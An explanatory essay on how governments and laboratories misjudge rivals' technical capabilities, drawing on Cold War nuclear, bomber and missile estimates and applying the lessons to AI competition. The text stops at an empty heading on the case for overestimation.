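# How Research and Policy Communities Misjudge Distant Rivals' Technical Capabilities

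## What counts as misjudging a rival's capability?

Governments, companies and research laboratories often have to estimate what a rival can build, usually without seeing its work directly. During the Cold War, American and British intelligence agencies made such estimates about Soviet bombers and Indian plutonium. AI companies and officials now make them about foreign AI developers. These estimates influence budgets, export controls and arms programmes, so mistakes can be expensive.

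In an invented example, a laboratory finishes a new AI system and announces that its nearest foreign competitor is 18 months behind. Six months later, the competitor has a system that can do everything the first one can. The *lag*, which is the time between the leader reaching a given level of capability and a rival reaching the same level, was therefore 6 months. Subtracting the actual lag from the estimated one gives an error of +12 months. The positive sign means the judgement was an *underestimate*, because the competitor was faster than the laboratory thought. If the competitor had needed 30 months, the error would have been −12 months. That would have been an *overestimate*, in which the laboratory credited its rival with more than it could do, or with doing it sooner than it did.

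*Capability* means what an actor could do with the knowledge, people, equipment and materials it has, whether or not it chooses to. *Intent* is what the actor has decided or wishes to do. The date on which a rival succeeds depends on both, so analysts often state capability as a conditional. In July 1965 Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee judged that India could test a first plutonium device within 12 to 18 months of deciding to. Bollfrass (2021) compares American, British and West German estimates of two nuclear programmes in *Separating Isotope Facts from Fallacies* and scores this one as an overstatement. The size of the error depends on the starting date used. India exploded its first device in May 1974, more than seven years after the committee's window would have closed if India had decided at once. But India formally restarted work on nuclear devices only in 1972, and the error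 is less than a year if the window is counted from then.

### Building one, building many, using them, wanting them

People tend to conflate four questions about a rival's capability, and an estimate can be right on one but badly wrong on another. The questions are whether the rival can build a first example of a technology, produce it in quantity, and put it to use, and whether it wants to.

The Soviet heavy bomber of the 1950s is a simple case. The M-4 Bison, a new jet bomber, appeared at the 1954 May Day parade in Moscow. At a display the next year, apparently the same ten aircraft flew around the reviewing stand in different formations, and Western observers thought they saw at least 20. With an allowance for aircraft under repair, that implied a fleet of up to 40, according to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, a chapter of its collection of Cold War estimates, *Intentions and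 Capabilities* (1996). American analysts were right that the Soviet Union could build such an aircraft but greatly overestimated how many it would field. *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, by the former CIA analyst Garthoff, records that between 1955 and 1957 they projected 700 to 800 heavy bombers, but the Soviet Union never fielded more than 150, plus 50 fitted out as tankers.

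The analysts also overestimated the Soviet Union's ability to use the bombers it had. Its large fleet of medium bombers needed refuelling in flight to threaten most of North America, and in 1954 the analysts expected it to have 850 tankers by 1959. It acquired about 70. Soviet leaders also never wanted heavy bombers as much as Washington assumed, and by the late 1950s they had decided to concentrate on missiles.

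In a March 1956 estimate, the analysts wrote that the Soviet Union "could acquire" the forces they described and probably would, but that they could not say with confidence it would have them. They listed a switch to missiles among the things that might upset the figures. Still, the figures rested on a judgement that Soviet rulers would put substantial effort into long-range bombers, so what looked like a measure of capability was in good part a guess about intent. Garthoff describes a wider imbalance of this kind, in which the agencies devoted nearly all of their collection and analysis to capabilities and often simply assumed Soviet intentions.

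India's programme shows that the stages can be years apart. In August 1972 US intelligence put the odds at roughly even that India would test a device in the next several years and label it peaceful, which it did. The same analysts expected India to go on to make a small number of devices usable as weapons, but India decided on an arsenal only in 1989. British analysts made the reverse error with Argentina. In 1979 they found no evidence that its government intended to build nuclear weapons, a conclusion that Bollfrass considers fair, but they missed a uranium enrichment plant that Argentina was building in secret. Across both countries, he finds, the agencies usually described current capabilities accurately but had much more trouble judging intent and where a programme was heading.

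### What makes a rival distant

A rival is distant when borders, language, secrecy or separate professional circles make direct contact rare. The Soviet Union of the 1950s was distant in nearly all of these ways. Its police made it very hard to recruit informants, and outsiders saw its armed forces mainly at events the state controlled, such as parades.

Physical distance matters less than contact with the rival. Argentina was an ocean away from West Germany, which had a weaker intelligence service than the United States or Britain. But West German firms sold Argentina nuclear equipment and the two countries exchanged personnel, and Bollfrass finds that this cooperation gave West German analysts deep insight into what Argentina could do. Contact was less helpful for judging intent. India was an open democracy that did not hide its nuclear facilities, yet foreign analysts with plenty of material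 still struggled to tell what its leaders would decide.

In AI, people usually measure a rival's lag against *frontier models*, which are among the most capable in existence at a given time. An *open-weight model* is one whose trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can download, run and modify. When a rival releases its models this way, as the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek does, outsiders can test them for themselves. This removes some of the distance, but outsiders still cannot see what the laboratory has held back or whether it owns enough chips to serve the model to millions of users. *Distillation* means training one AI model on the outputs of another to copy its abilities. A rival that reaches the frontier by distillation has closed the lag in model capability, but it has not shown that it could have done so without the leader's model to copy.

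### Why one miss does not show bias

*Bias* is a tendency to err in the same direction across many judgements, so the invented laboratory's single 12-month miss cannot establish it. Suppose the laboratory makes four such estimates, with errors of +12, −10, +3 and −5 months. Its average miss is 7.5 months, so it judges poorly, but the errors cancel and show no bias. A second laboratory has errors of +9, +6, +8 and +7 months. Its average miss is also 7.5 months, but every one is an underestimate. The first estimate from each laboratory would not have revealed this difference. Even four misses in one direction are weak evidence of bias, since a judge who is equally likely to err either way will produce such a run one time in eight. They are weaker evidence still if the judgements rely on the same information. The bomber projections of 1955, 1956 and 1957 drew on much the same assumptions, so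 they are closer to one repeated mistake than to three separate ones.

Famous misjudgments are also an unrepresentative sample. The bomber gap and the missile gap that followed it are both well-known overestimates. In the missile gap, US agencies forecast hundreds of Soviet intercontinental missiles, but the true number in 1961 was four. Garthoff also lists several underestimates from the 1950s, including those of Soviet military manpower early in the decade, the medium bomber force from 1954 to 1957, and production of uranium for bombs. None of these became a public issue, so anyone who works from the famous cases will think US agencies overestimated Soviet capabilities more consistently than they did.

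Institutions still react to single misses. *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) describes "accountability ping-pong," in which critics blame the agencies for a false alarm, then for a missed threat. A miss can lead analysts to overcorrect. After India's 1974 nuclear test surprised them, Western analysts portrayed the country as keener on nuclear weapons than it was, and Bollfrass thinks they were partly compensating for the earlier failure.

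The alternative is to score many judgements, which intelligence organisations seldom do. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) scored 1,514 forecasts from one unit's reports between 2005 and 2011. Each forecast carried a numerical probability, and subject experts established what had happened. The researchers squared the gap between each stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not), then averaged the squares to get the Brier score. The unit scored 0.074, on a scale where perfect foresight scores 0 and always saying 50 per cent scores 0.25.

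The large sample also showed that the analysts were underconfident, which no single forecast could have revealed. When the researchers moved every "75 per cent" up to 90, and made similar adjustments along the scale, the typical gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies fell from 12.7 percentage points to 4.6. In a follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2017) found the same underconfidence in 2,013 forecasts that used words such as "likely" instead of numbers. The forecasts in the 2014 study covered geopolitical events, mostly within about a year, so the unit's good results are weak evidence about anyone's ability to judge a rival's engineering several years out.

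Scoring also requires a clear question. About a fifth of the numerical forecasts that Mandel and Barnes collected had ambiguous outcomes, typically because the analysts had not defined the event clearly enough. "Eighteen months behind" is similarly ambiguous unless the analyst specifies which tests to use and whether a demonstration counts or only a working product. A verdict of right or wrong can mislead even when the question is clear. In 1969 the Joint Intelligence Committee predicted that India would not develop a nuclear capability within five years. India's test came five years and four months later, so the prediction was literally correct, but a minister who relied on it would have been poorly served.

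In *Beyond the binary*, Ikani (2025) argues for treating the success of warnings as a matter of degree, and for judging separately whether the analysis was accurate and timely, whether it reached the right people, and whether they were receptive. On that view, a laboratory whose analyst estimated six months and whose director ignored the memo has a different problem from one whose analyst estimated 18 months.

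An estimate may also change the outcome it predicts. Suppose a government reads that a competitor is six months behind and cuts off its supply of chips, and the competitor then takes 18 months to catch up. The estimate will be recorded as an overestimate of the competitor's capability, although it may have been sound when the analyst wrote it. Garthoff faults American estimators for treating Soviet intentions and forces as fixed, when American policy, including policy based on their own estimates, could alter both.

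### Scoring when the answer is known

Anyone who scores an old estimate already knows the outcome, and that knowledge distorts the score. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of a 1975 paper, Fischhoff (2003) gave students a 150-word account of the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. Students who were not told the result put the chance of a British victory at 33.8 per cent on average, while those told that the British had won put it at 57.2 per cent. False reports also raised estimates. Students falsely told that the Gurkhas had won put the chance of a Gurkha victory at 38.4 per cent, compared with 21.3 per cent among those told no result.

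Over six such trials, telling students that an outcome had occurred raised the probability they assigned to it by an average of 10.8 percentage points. It also changed which facts they thought were important. The fact that British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses seemed highly relevant to students who believed the British had won and rather irrelevant to those who believed the British had lost. When Fischhoff asked students to answer as if they did not know the result, they could not do it.

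Richards Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (CIA, 1999) applies this work to intelligence. Heuer slightly overstates the result when he reports that hearing an outcome roughly doubles its perceived probability. The odds doubled, but the average probability rose from 25 per cent to about 36. This doesn't affect his main point that analysts remember their forecasts as better than they were, readers underrate how much a report taught them, and investigators conclude that a surprise was easier to foresee than it was. In one experiment, 119 people estimated the chances of various events during President Nixon's 1972 visits to Peking and Moscow. Three to six months later, 84 per cent of them remembered giving higher probabilities than they really had to events they believed had occurred. Most of the evidence comes from students, but Heuer found a similar effect in a small trial with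 intelligence analysts, which he acknowledged was imperfect.

Hindsight also makes warning signs look rarer, and therefore more informative, than they were. Kern, Gustafson and Hansen (2026), in *Leveraging data science to investigate intelligence failures*, used language-analysis software to study more than 45,000 US State Department cables about Afghanistan and Iran from the years before the Soviet invasion and the Iranian Revolution. Unusual cables were no more common just before the two crises than in calmer years. Some from the mid-1970s pointed to upheavals that never came, and analysts were right to disregard them. The study covers only one channel of reporting, and it concerns political shocks rather than technology. But someone reviewing the laboratory's files after the competitor caught up would make the same mistake if they treated a research paper or a burst of hiring as an obvious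 clue without counting the similar papers and hirings that had led nowhere.

In experiments, subjects who had been told about hindsight bias still showed it. Heuer's CIA book suggests a check that may help. The reviewer asks whether the opposite outcome would have seemed predictable from the same information. For the 18-month estimate, that means asking whether the evidence on file could have explained a lag of 30 months as well as a lag of 6.

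## What happened when atomic scientists and missile analysts judged their rivals?

### The fear of a German bomb

The chemist Otto Hahn and his colleagues in Berlin discovered nuclear fission, the splitting of heavy atoms, in 1938. Physicists elsewhere soon saw that fission might make a bomb possible and that Germany had a head start. In August 1939 Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard, émigrés in the United States, wrote to President Roosevelt to urge American work on a bomb. In Britain the refugees Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls also feared a German bomb, and in March 1940 they wrote the first clear account of how a uranium bomb would work.

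In *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?* (2015), Wellerstein dates the height of American fears to mid-1942, just as the United States was moving from research to production. That June, Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago laboratory of the American bomb programme, wrote in a memo that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, "they should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943". The American bombs were not due until 1944. Compton had seen no intelligence about German work, but assumed that German physicists knew as much as his own and might have started earlier. The memo also served his purposes, because he wanted the American programme to move faster.

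His assumption was nearly right about the physics. In *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?*, Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026) compare the two countries' experimental reactors and find them roughly level until the middle of 1942, when each first produced more neutrons than it absorbed. The difference was in scale. The German experiment in Leipzig used 570 kilograms of uranium. By December, Enrico Fermi's reactor in Chicago contained about 40 tonnes of uranium metal and oxide and 350 tonnes of graphite. Germany made less than 14 tonnes of uranium metal in the entire war.

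By then German officials had decided against a large programme. In December 1941, with the war in Russia going badly, the army received orders to drop research that would not produce usable results during the war, and it soon handed the uranium work back to a civilian research council. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, concluded in June 1942 that a bomb was out of reach and backed the V-2 rocket instead. The V-2 cost about 2 billion marks, while the whole wartime nuclear effort cost around 10 million.

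Popp and colleagues argue that Germany never really started building a bomb, rather than trying and failing. Nobody there wrote an equivalent of the Frisch–Peierls memorandum, so officials had no basis for deciding to spend billions. Popp and colleagues think a uranium bomb was beyond Germany's means, but that the country might just have managed a few plutonium bombs by 1944 if it had begun a concerted effort around mid-1940. The historian Mark Walker, whom they dispute, holds that the scientists worked as hard as they could with the materials they had, and that whether this counts as trying depends on what "try" means. On either account, Compton's date of 1943 was a large overestimate of German progress.

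The Allies discovered this slowly. By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that the German work was going nowhere. Its officers could easily account for the movements of Werner Heisenberg, Germany's leading nuclear physicist, and they saw no sign of the factories that a bomb would need. General Leslie Groves, who directed the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, replied in January 1944 that the Allies could not disregard the threat until someone had explained away the reports of German raw materials and the early interest of German scientists. By June, Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, was describing the race to congressmen in the past tense. In November, Samuel Goudsmit, the scientific head of a mission that searched German laboratories behind the advancing armies, concluded that Germany had no bomb and was not likely to have one soon.

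Some of the evidence had been available in libraries. German journals published about 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays during the war, many by people whom any German bomb project would have needed. Peierls went through this literature in the early years of the war and found no sign of a crash programme. His finding was suggestive but not conclusive, because a government hiding a bomb project might keep its physicists publishing. In March 1944, J. Robert Oppenheimer, the head of the Los Alamos laboratory, examined a paper that seemed to reveal German ignorance and warned that the ignorance might be feigned. Popp and colleagues think the Americans probably never reviewed the German literature systematically, although doing so would have taken very few resources.

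The programme continued despite the better information. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, was the only scientist to leave Los Alamos when it became clear that Germany was not a competitor. The United States used the bombs against Japan, which had no serious programme of its own.

### The German physicists at Farm Hall

German physicists had made the opposite mistake. From July 1945 the British held ten of them at Farm Hall, an English country house, and recorded their conversations with hidden microphones. German History in Documents and Images' *Transcript of Surreptitiously Taped Conversations among German Nuclear Physicists at Farm Hall* includes the evening of 6 August, when they learned of Hiroshima. Heisenberg said, "I don't believe a word of the whole thing." Hahn had thought a bomb would be impossible for another twenty years. Heisenberg recalled that about a year earlier someone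 at the Foreign Office had told him the Americans were threatening to drop a uranium bomb on Dresden. When the official asked whether this was possible, Heisenberg had said with complete conviction that it was not.

Bernstein and Cassidy write in *Bomb Apologetics* that the group had thought itself far ahead of the Allies. The physicists had seen some signs that the Americans were working on the problem. Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, a close colleague of Heisenberg, had received a letter in 1940 from an acquaintance who was separating isotopes with General Electric, and Hahn had noticed American interest in the scientific work that reached him until that year. Gottstein recounts, however, that by 1941 Heisenberg had concluded that a bomb was feasible in principle but beyond Germany's means in wartime, and probably beyond its enemies' too.

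A technical error made the task look harder than it was. Heisenberg told Hahn that evening how much uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that can sustain an explosion, he thought a bomb would need. He wanted to split about 10<sup>24</sup> atoms. If each fission releases two neutrons, the number of fissions doubles at every step, so the reaction needs about 80 steps. He assumed a neutron travels about 6 centimetres between collisions, in a random direction each time, so over 80 steps it would drift about 6 × √80, or 54 centimetres. He used this distance as the radius of the lump, which he estimated would weigh about a ton.

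Bernstein and Cassidy point out that a uranium sphere of that size would weigh 13 tons, more than any bomber of the war could carry. The method was also wrong, because a chain reaction grows as long as neutrons cause new fissions faster than they escape through the surface, and a much smaller lump is enough for that. The American plant at Oak Ridge had made about 70 kilograms of enriched uranium by mid-August, enough for one bomb. Heisenberg admitted to Hahn that he had never worked out the figure because he had never believed that anyone could obtain pure uranium-235. He presented the outlines of a proper calculation to the others eight days later.

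Still, the German physicists had estimated fairly well how long a bomb would take. In 1942 they told Speer that building one would take at least three to five years with the resources they had. The Manhattan Project formally began that August and exploded its first device almost three years later. But the physicists failed to imagine that a richer enemy would spend 2 billion dollars and employ more than a hundred thousand people at once on something so uncertain. At Farm Hall they kept returning to the size of the project. Paul Harteck, who had worked on heavy water, said they could never have employed 56,000 workmen.

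The recordings are better evidence of what these men expected than of what they had wanted. Within days they were saying that they had chosen not to build a bomb for Hitler, and Max von Laue, who was there, later described how this story developed over meals. Bernstein and Cassidy reject the story, partly because von Weizsäcker had volunteered an idea for a bomb material to the army in 1940. But the physicists' disbelief came before they had agreed on any story.

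### When would the Soviet Union have a bomb?

After 1945 the Americans wanted to know how long they would be the only country with an atomic bomb. Their monopoly lasted four years, until the Soviet Union tested its first device on 29 August 1949 at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. *How Long Until Armageddon?* (Gordin) and *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) collect many of the predictions, and the table gives the error in each prediction to the nearest year. As before, a positive error is an underestimate.

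| Estimator | Date of estimate | Expected date of first Soviet bomb | Error in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leo Szilard | October 1945 | 1951 | +2 |
| General Groves | November 1945 | 1960 to 1965, probably the later date | +11 to +16 |
| Senator Arthur Vandenberg | December 1945 | 1947 | −2 |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | 1951 | +2 |
| Arthur Compton | May 1948 | 1952 at the earliest | at least +3 |
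| Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee | July 1948 | January 1951 | +1 |
| CIA | July 1948 to August 1949 | Mid-1953 | +4 |

Nearly all of these are underestimates. Vandenberg's first guess was an overestimate, but within six months he had changed it to about five years, like everyone else. Compton, who had expected German bombs in 1943, now said he would not be surprised if the Soviet Union had none before 1970.

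Groves focused on industrial capacity. He knew how much construction the American bomb had taken, and he asked the companies that had done it whether the Soviet Union could do the same. Houghton (2014), in *(W)Archives*, describes these conversations. In May 1945 a senior official of the chemical company DuPont told Groves that workers at an ammonia plant the company had built in Moscow were so unskilled that they let machinery "pound itself to death". On 1 June four more industrialists gave their views to the committee planning post-war nuclear policy. The president of Westinghouse thought the Soviet Union would need three years or more, with captured German help, to get an electromagnetic separation plant fully running. The vice president of Union Carbide estimated at least ten years for a gaseous diffusion plant. Walter Carpenter, the president of DuPont, estimated at least four or five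 years for a plutonium works like the one at Hanford in Washington state, if the Soviet Union already had the basic plans.

Hanford was the relevant example because the first Soviet device used plutonium. Carpenter's estimate of four or five years was close to the truth, so the industrialists' evidence did not require a figure as long as 20 years. Groves's estimates varied more than his reputation suggests. Over three months in 1945, he told the War Department about ten years, the House of Representatives 5 to 20, and the Senate 15 to 20. But in June 1948 he was still telling magazine readers that the Soviet Union would have needed a decade even if the Americans had sent it complete blueprints when Japan surrendered. Houghton calls this *mirror-imaging*, the assumption that a rival builds as one's own side would.

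Groves also knew that an Anglo-American trust under his control had secretly bought up 97 per cent of the world's known uranium ore, mostly from the Belgian Congo. CIA analysts, like Groves, relied heavily on the Soviet Union's apparent shortage of ore. They were physicists and engineers, many from the Manhattan Project's intelligence section. By 1948 they were getting almost no useful scientific information from the Soviet Union, so they worked from what they could measure. Pre-war geological surveys seemed to show that the country had very little good ore, and the analysts fitted these figures to the American timetable. In October 1946 they estimated that the first Soviet bomb would come between 1950 and 1953. By mid-1948 they had settled on mid-1953 as the most probable date, which was more precise but less accurate.

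They had evidence to the contrary. In December 1946 an engineer at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the works was making very pure calcium and sending it to the Soviet Union. By January it was shipping 30 tons a month, while the entire United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium of that purity can extract uranium metal from ore, and no non-nuclear use could account for so much of it. A source at the works later supplied shipping papers for three rail cars bound for a Soviet uranium plant. The analysts calculated that the calcium was enough to produce 60 tons of uranium metal a month, and concluded that the Soviet Union seemed to be building two large plutonium reactors.

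They did not believe their own calculation, because the geological surveys showed too little ore to supply such reactors. In June 1947 they concluded that the Soviet Union probably had no more than a small pilot reactor. In fact it was already mining deposits in the Urals and had learned to use ore containing as little as 1 or 2 per cent uranium. Steury suggests that scientists used to hard data may have been uncomfortable with reports from spies. But both the calculation and the surveys were based on physical measurements, and the geological figures were older and much less direct.

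The June 1947 analysts also calculated that if Soviet progress matched the American pace from then on, the first bomb could not come before January 1950. The actual test came only four months before this worst-case date. The British committee also relied mainly on the ore shortage, yet its estimate was within a year and a half of the actual date. The CIA's large error came from judging that the shortage would probably delay the Soviet bomb several years beyond what the American timetable implied.

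Szilard, Bethe and Seitz gave more weight to physics. Many Manhattan Project scientists had met Soviet physicists before the war and thought them as capable as anyone at Los Alamos. Bethe and Seitz also considered a country's motives, industry and access to uranium, and estimated that it would need five years to build a bomb. But Oppenheimer wrote in April 1948 that the Soviet Union would not have a bomb "for a long time to come". Six years later he told a hearing that this had been "a bad guess".

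Gordin notes that people with more access to secrets tended to give longer estimates, and that the shorter estimates were closer. He doesn't think the physicists simply understood the problem better. Groves had focused on the uranium shortage and the ruined economy, and these slowed the Soviet project most. But he had not accounted for Stalin, who could strip factories from eastern Europe and force an impoverished country to pay for a bomb regardless of the harm to civilians.

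Espionage also helped the Soviet program. Lobner notes in *CIA's 1950 Nuclear Security Assessments After the Soviet's First Nuclear Test* that Soviet agents inside the Manhattan Project passed on a great deal of information, and that the first Soviet device may have been very similar to the Nagasaki bomb. None of the estimators explicitly allowed for this. Groves, who knew the most about the spying, seems not to have considered it, and the CIA maintained until at least 1950 that the Soviet Union had gained nothing from it. Burr (2009), in the introduction to a collection of declassified records on the test, estimates that espionage saved the Soviets a year or two. Without it, the test would probably have come in 1950 or 1951. Szilard, Bethe, Seitz and the British, who did not know about this help, expected the test at about that time.

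Marginal Revolution's *Estimating when the Soviets could produce a nuclear weapon* (2010) credits one institution, the Air Force, with getting the date right. This is weak evidence that its analysis was better. The Air Force was the main service for delivering nuclear weapons, and Gordin thinks that gave it a reason to prefer an early date, just as the Navy had a reason to prefer a late one. An interagency assessment from Air Force intelligence files, written six weeks before the test, still gave mid-1953.

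The widespread agreement on "five years" was also less reassuring than it looked. Gordin shows that forecasters repeated the number in 1945, 1947 and 1949 without moving the starting date, and often did not specify whether they meant a working reactor, a test or a stockpile. The CIA's forecast date of mid-1953 was five years from the summer of 1948.

On 3 September 1949 an American weather aircraft picked up radioactive debris from the Soviet test. On the 20th the CIA issued a paper that still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb, and on the 23rd President Truman announced the test. The CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, told a congressional committee that his agency had been wrong by only "a few months". He was counting from mid-1950, the earliest date his analysts had thought possible, while the committee's chairman read out the date they had called most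 probable.

The surprise contributed to NSC 68, an April 1950 government report calling for a massive military build-up, and to the abolition of the CIA office responsible for the estimate. American estimates also quickly went from underestimating Soviet capability to overestimating it. In October 1949 Air Force intelligence judged that the Soviet Union could already deliver atomic bombs to the north-western United States. The Soviet Union had only a handful of deliverable weapons at the end of 1951, and did not make them in quantity until 1953.

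### Bombers, missiles and Khrushchev's bluff

During the bomber gap, American analysts again overestimated the Soviet Union, projecting hundreds of heavy bombers while the United States expanded its own force to more than 2,500 bombers between 1954 and 1957. According to Belfield (2022), in *Are you really in a race?*, the Soviet Union made only 93 of the M-4 bombers that had caused so much alarm, and design flaws kept them from reaching the continental United States.

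The missile gap began with a real Soviet lead. On 21 August 1957 the Soviet Union successfully tested an intercontinental ballistic missile, and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. An American missile test had failed that June, another in December succeeded only over a short range, and the United States did not have a full success until November 1958. In November 1957 the Gaither Report, written by a panel of outside experts, warned President Eisenhower of a missile gap.

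At about this time Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, became an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked mainly for the Air Force. In his memoir *The Doomsday Machine*, which Belfield draws on heavily, Ellsberg recalls that in 1958 the Air Force and CIA expected the Soviets to have several hundred missiles by 1960 or 1961, perhaps even by 1959, and thousands later in the decade. A few hundred might have been enough to destroy most American bombers on the ground and leave the United States unable to retaliate.

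Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged this belief by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". American analysts had faced a similar claim in November 1947, when the Soviet foreign minister hinted that the atomic bomb was no longer a secret, nearly two years before the first Soviet test. They rightly did not take him at his word, and kept their estimates of when the Soviets would have a bomb. Khrushchev was lying about how many missiles he had, but his boasts were harder to dismiss because Sputnik had shown everyone that his country could build one.

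Ellsberg writes that a new intelligence estimate in 1961 showed that the Soviet Union had four of these missiles, all at Plesetsk, while the United States had about forty. The declassified estimates give different figures. Belfield's chronology attributes the figure of four to an estimate of 7 June 1961, but in that estimate the agencies still credited the Soviet Union with 50 to 100 launchers. On 21 September, after satellite photographs had given them much better evidence, they cut their estimate to 10 to 25 launchers able to hit the United States.

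These figures are compatible if four is a count of missiles and the September range is an estimate. Belfield describes the four as missiles that had been "observed", and Garthoff also gives four as the true number. The range of 10 to 25 seems to have allowed for launchers that the satellites had not found. If so, even the corrected estimate was several times the true number. Ellsberg's ratio of ten to one in America's favour is fair in hindsight, but officials using the September figures would have seen an advantage of between about 1.6 and 4 to one, and even that meant there was no missile gap.

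Ellsberg thought the small number of missiles revealed Soviet intentions as well as changing the military balance. He believed the Soviet Union could have built many more in the years since its first test, and so had chosen not to at the only time when a surprise attack might have disarmed the United States. This undermined the belief at RAND that Soviet leaders were bent on conquest as Hitler had been. The analysts had misjudged Khrushchev's intentions more than Soviet production capacity.

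American missile building did not slow down when the gap disappeared. On 21 October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy defence secretary, gave a speech that let Soviet leaders know the United States had seen through their bluff. Nine days later the Soviet Union exploded the Tsar Bomba, the largest nuclear weapon ever tested. Belfield treats the test as part of the response to the speech, but Khrushchev had announced it on 17 October, before the speech. Belfield also suggests that the speech helped to bring on the Cuban missile crisis a year later, which is possible but much harder to establish.

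### Belfield's argument and the replies

Haydn Belfield, a researcher on catastrophic risks, draws a general warning from the German bomb and the missile gap. He argues that in both cases able, well-meaning people became convinced that they were racing a totalitarian enemy and persuaded their government to sprint. Germany had decided against a bomb programme in 1942, and the Soviet Union decided in 1958 not to build up its missiles, so the United States was racing alone. Belfield thinks these sprints may have brought forward nuclear weapons by about a decade and the build-up of intercontinental missiles by about five years. Both figures are guesses about what would have happened otherwise, and he claims only that they are plausible.

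He finds part of the explanation for how such beliefs survive among intelligent people in Ellsberg's memories of RAND. Ellsberg worked seventy-hour weeks in his first summer, reading secret studies late into the night. People came and went at all hours, and at lunch they talked only about work. Nearly every department was working on the same problem, how to deter a Soviet surprise attack in the next few years. Ellsberg and another young colleague did not join the generous pension plan because neither expected to live to collect it.

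People at RAND disagreed openly. When Ellsberg gave an opinion in his first meeting, Herman Kahn, one of RAND's best-known strategists, told him he was absolutely wrong. Ellsberg was delighted and felt he had found a home. But the analysts argued about how to respond to the missile gap, and almost everyone accepted that it existed. Their information came from secret estimates that outsiders could not check. Ellsberg later wrote, "My clearances had been my undoing." Even at dinner parties, the men discussed classified matters in corners, away from their wives, who had no clearances. Army and Navy officers who doubted the gap had little influence.

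This is one man's account, written long afterwards when he had come to regret the work, so it may make RAND seem more uniform than it was. It is still useful evidence of how a group can argue fiercely without ever testing its central assumption. Belfield sees the same urgency, long hours and sense of secret insight among people who work on AI risk. He worries that they might one day support a crash programme to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most tasks) because they believe a Chinese programme is about to win. He advises finding out whether the rival is really racing and being wary of secret evidence, and he reminds scientists that governments cannot run such programmes without them.

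Some readers replied that Belfield was judging the atomic scientists with hindsight. In 1940 nobody in Britain or America knew what Germany would decide. Germany had discovered fission, had excellent physicists and was conquering its neighbours, and a German monopoly on the bomb could have been catastrophic. Even a modest chance of that could justify a large programme, although the same reasoning can sustain a fear after the evidence has turned against it. Wellerstein also thinks the fears were defensible until 1942, when America and Germany were in similar positions. Belfield accepts that the scientists were arguably right to begin.

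This reply does less to justify what came later. Another reader pointed out that Rotblat left on the basis of information that other scientists at Los Alamos also had. Nearly everyone else continued. The original reason for the project was good in 1940, but it no longer applied by late 1944, and continuing needed a different one, such as ending the war with Japan.

Another objection was that Belfield had chosen two cases that suited his conclusion. He mentions in passing that the United States also underestimated how quickly the Soviet Union would get the bomb, but he does not adjust his lessons to account for this. Belfield agreed that two selected episodes, told mostly from two books, could not show which mistake is more common. He said he had meant only to give people a cautionary tale to remember when someone tells them they are in a race. But the lesson of the German scare, to doubt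 reports of enemy bomb programmes, could have misled an official in 1948 by giving him one more reason to ignore the calcium from Bitterfeld.

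## Do experts more often overrate or underrate their rivals?

Several researchers have scored long runs of estimates to find out which mistake is more common. Most of this work concerns nuclear *proliferation*, the spread of nuclear weapons to more countries, because intelligence agencies wrote about it for decades and governments have since declassified many of the papers. The results conflict. One researcher counts ten underestimates for every overestimate, while two others find that overestimates were the most common result for American agencies.

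### Bollfrass's count

Alexander Bollfrass spent several years in government archives comparing how well American, British, West German and East German intelligence tracked foreign nuclear programmes during the Cold War. In a 2018 article for Good Authority, a political science website, he reported that American and British estimates were correct well over 90 per cent of the time, with the Americans doing best, while continental European agencies were wrong about half the time. Since the 1960s, underestimates have been ten times as common as overestimates.

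If 95 of every 100 estimates are right and underestimates outnumber overestimates ten to one, fewer than one estimate in 200 is an overestimate. Bollfrass therefore treats the exaggeration of Iraq's weapons in 2003 as a major exception. In *The Half-Lives of Others*, a summary of the same project, he says he concentrated on the programmes of West Germany, China, India, Argentina and Pakistan.

His 2021 comparison of India and Argentina, *Separating Isotope Facts from Fallacies*, defines an estimate as a complete analysis of how close a country was to having nuclear weapons, issued in the name of an agency or government body and presented to senior decision-makers. This definition excludes the vast majority of intelligence reports, which describe single events. It also excludes public statements, because policy motives may have shaped them.

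Clear overestimates were a minority for both countries, and some of those about India came from assuming it would copy its rivals. In October 1964, days after China's first nuclear test, American agencies judged it more likely than not that India would decide to develop nuclear weapons within a few years. They thought it could have about a dozen by 1970, but India had no such arsenal for another two decades.

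The same assumption later led to underestimates. In December 1973 Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee thought India was unlikely to develop nuclear weapons unless China seemed to be planning a full-scale attack or Pakistan took practical steps towards a bomb. The committee acknowledged that India might develop a "peaceful" nuclear explosive, which is what India called the device it tested five months later. But Bollfrass thinks Western analysts missed India's preparations partly because they were watching China so closely.

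West German intelligence did better in this comparison than an error rate of one in two would suggest. That may be because the comparison includes only a handful of its papers, and because these mostly reported facts without much analysis, which, as Bollfrass notes, gave the agency little opportunity to be wrong.

### The case for overestimation

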